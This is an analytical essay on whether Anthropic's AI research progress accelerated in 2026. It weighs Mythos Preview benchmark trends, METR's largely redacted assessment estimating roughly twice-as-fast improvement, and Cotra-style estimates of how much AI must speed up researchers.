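If a developer has been behind the rest of the industry, its new model can be far above the developer's own trend without being above the industry's. Ramez Naam used Claude to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and argued that the model was on trend when the trend line included other companies' models. At least one converted score, for Claude 3 Opus, appears not to match Epoch AI's published figure, so the calculation needs checking.

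*How good is Mythos?* reached nearly the same conclusion with a more careful method. It ran Epoch AI's published code on the benchmark results Anthropic reported and estimated a public ECI of 160.35. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro and adding a few other tests raised the estimate to 161.5.

| Measure | Months ahead of trend |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 5 to 7 |
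| Estimated public ECI, all developers | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| The same with different benchmarks | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 (3 to 13) |

Mythos Preview's ten-month lead over the trend on SWE-bench Verified is misleading. Scores on that test had barely moved for most of a year, which made the trend line too shallow. Mythos Preview's 93.9% must also include passes on many tasks that OpenAI had judged faulty. Finally, the comparison uses the announcement date for Mythos Preview but general release dates for other models, which makes Mythos Preview look further ahead than it was.

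Todd lists several possible reasons for the jump on Anthropic's own trend line: chance, Anthropic catching up on the ECI after years of scoring relatively low, a one-off increase in training compute, or a real acceleration on tasks that models carry out as agents. The comparison with other companies supports the catching-up explanation. Epoch AI's public data from that summer also supports it, since Claude Fable 5's record score in June was within about a point of the trend line for reasoning models. That result predates GPT-6 Astra and the other autumn releases, so it can't rule out a later acceleration.

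### METR's look inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing and the company's own use of AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

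The public part of the case rests on the AECI:

| Analysis of growth since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow stretch for Anthropic just before late 2025 may also have inflated the ratio. If the true earlier rate was 18 points a year rather than 15, a current rate of 29 would be 1.6 times as fast instead of 1.9.

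METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers, in which case including the other developers' models would hide some of the acceleration. These explanations have opposite implications, and the published data don't show which is right.

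METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That weakens one of Todd's explanations, at least for the period as a whole. If compute grew at its usual pace while scores rose twice as fast, Anthropic must have been getting more ability from each unit of compute, so a scaling-law forecast based on compute alone would have been too low.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, but it did not test the unreleased models, and its team was not unanimous. Readers therefore have the AECI trend,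 which supports a wide range of answers, and METR's word that the redacted evidence supports an answer close to 2.

The "twice as fast" figure also applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Anthropic's benchmarks for these tasks are increasingly saturated. METR considers their connection to wider real-world ability uncertain, so the figure does not show that intelligence in general is growing twice as fast.

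### A jump, a steeper line or both

Data from unreleased models weakens the case that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and leaves several points well above any trend line that assumes one jump and an unchanged rate.

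dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart using the largest type of model Anthropic had at each date, and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. Separating the jump from the slope matters for forecasting because a company can't repeat the jump every year, but the steeper slope might continue. From October 2026, the single steeper line adds 29 points in a year, while applying the 1.63 multiplier to Anthropic's earlier 15.5 points a year gives about 25.

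The cause is even harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although staff saw early signs of such contributions.

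OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 was about the same size, and nobody credited coding agents with it, because agents were not good enough then. That supports nostalgebraist's view that Anthropic got its one-off boost from reinforcement learning later. This view is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, especially for late 2025. It does less to explain why METR's team, having seen the hidden evidence, thought AI was the main cause a year later.

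### When AI speeds up the research

Doubling the rate of progress would require AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She assumes that a model's overall ability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If better methods normally provide half of the growth in effective compute (measured on a logarithmic scale) and training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If better methods normally provide two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

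Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power stayed fixed, researchers would have to work about 6 to 9 times as fast to triple or nearly triple the rate. Cotra widens the range to 4 to 9 times to allow for more uncertainty, and suggests about 10 times once the easiest discoveries have been made.

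The square root matters a lot, because with a fourth root instead, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would require researchers to work about 39 times as fast. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take a speed-up of about 40 times. In an informal October poll, its staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which fits Cotra's figure and is far below 40. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR treated the poll as very loose evidence.

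Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, instead estimated the effect of coding agents from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors were merging 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. Under Cotra's assumptions, that alone would not double overall progress.

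A past trend in scores already contains the efforts of researchers, including any help they got from AI. Extending it as a straight line assumes that extra help will be just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. To see what happens otherwise, suppose a company gains 30 points in a year, and every further 30 points doubles the speed of its research. The time each step takes then depends on how much more work it needs than the one before:

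| Step | Same work | 1.5 times as much | Twice as much | 3 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 30 points | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second 30 points | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third 30 points | 3 months | 7 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Fourth 30 points | 1.5 months | 5 months | 12 months | 41 months |

All four columns start from the same first year. In the "same work" column, any number of steps fits into two years. This is the hyperbolic curve in Epoch AI's comparison of formulas. In the "twice as much" column, the scores form a straight line even though AI contributes more at every step. So AI may be speeding up research even when the trend is steady, and one faster year doesn't show that the next will be faster still.

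Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, which is the evidence a reader would most need to choose between the columns. Computing power for experiments is one possible bottleneck, since ten times as many ideas are of limited use to a company that can't test them.

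Forecasts of the acceleration have been too low so far. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that its progress was not yet twice as fast, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

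Anthropic's scores over the next year will distinguish between some of these explanations. If the acceleration came from a one-off change of training method, the company's best scores should keep rising by roughly 29 points a year. If AI research is compounding, they should rise faster, and the difference should appear in unreleased models before public ones.
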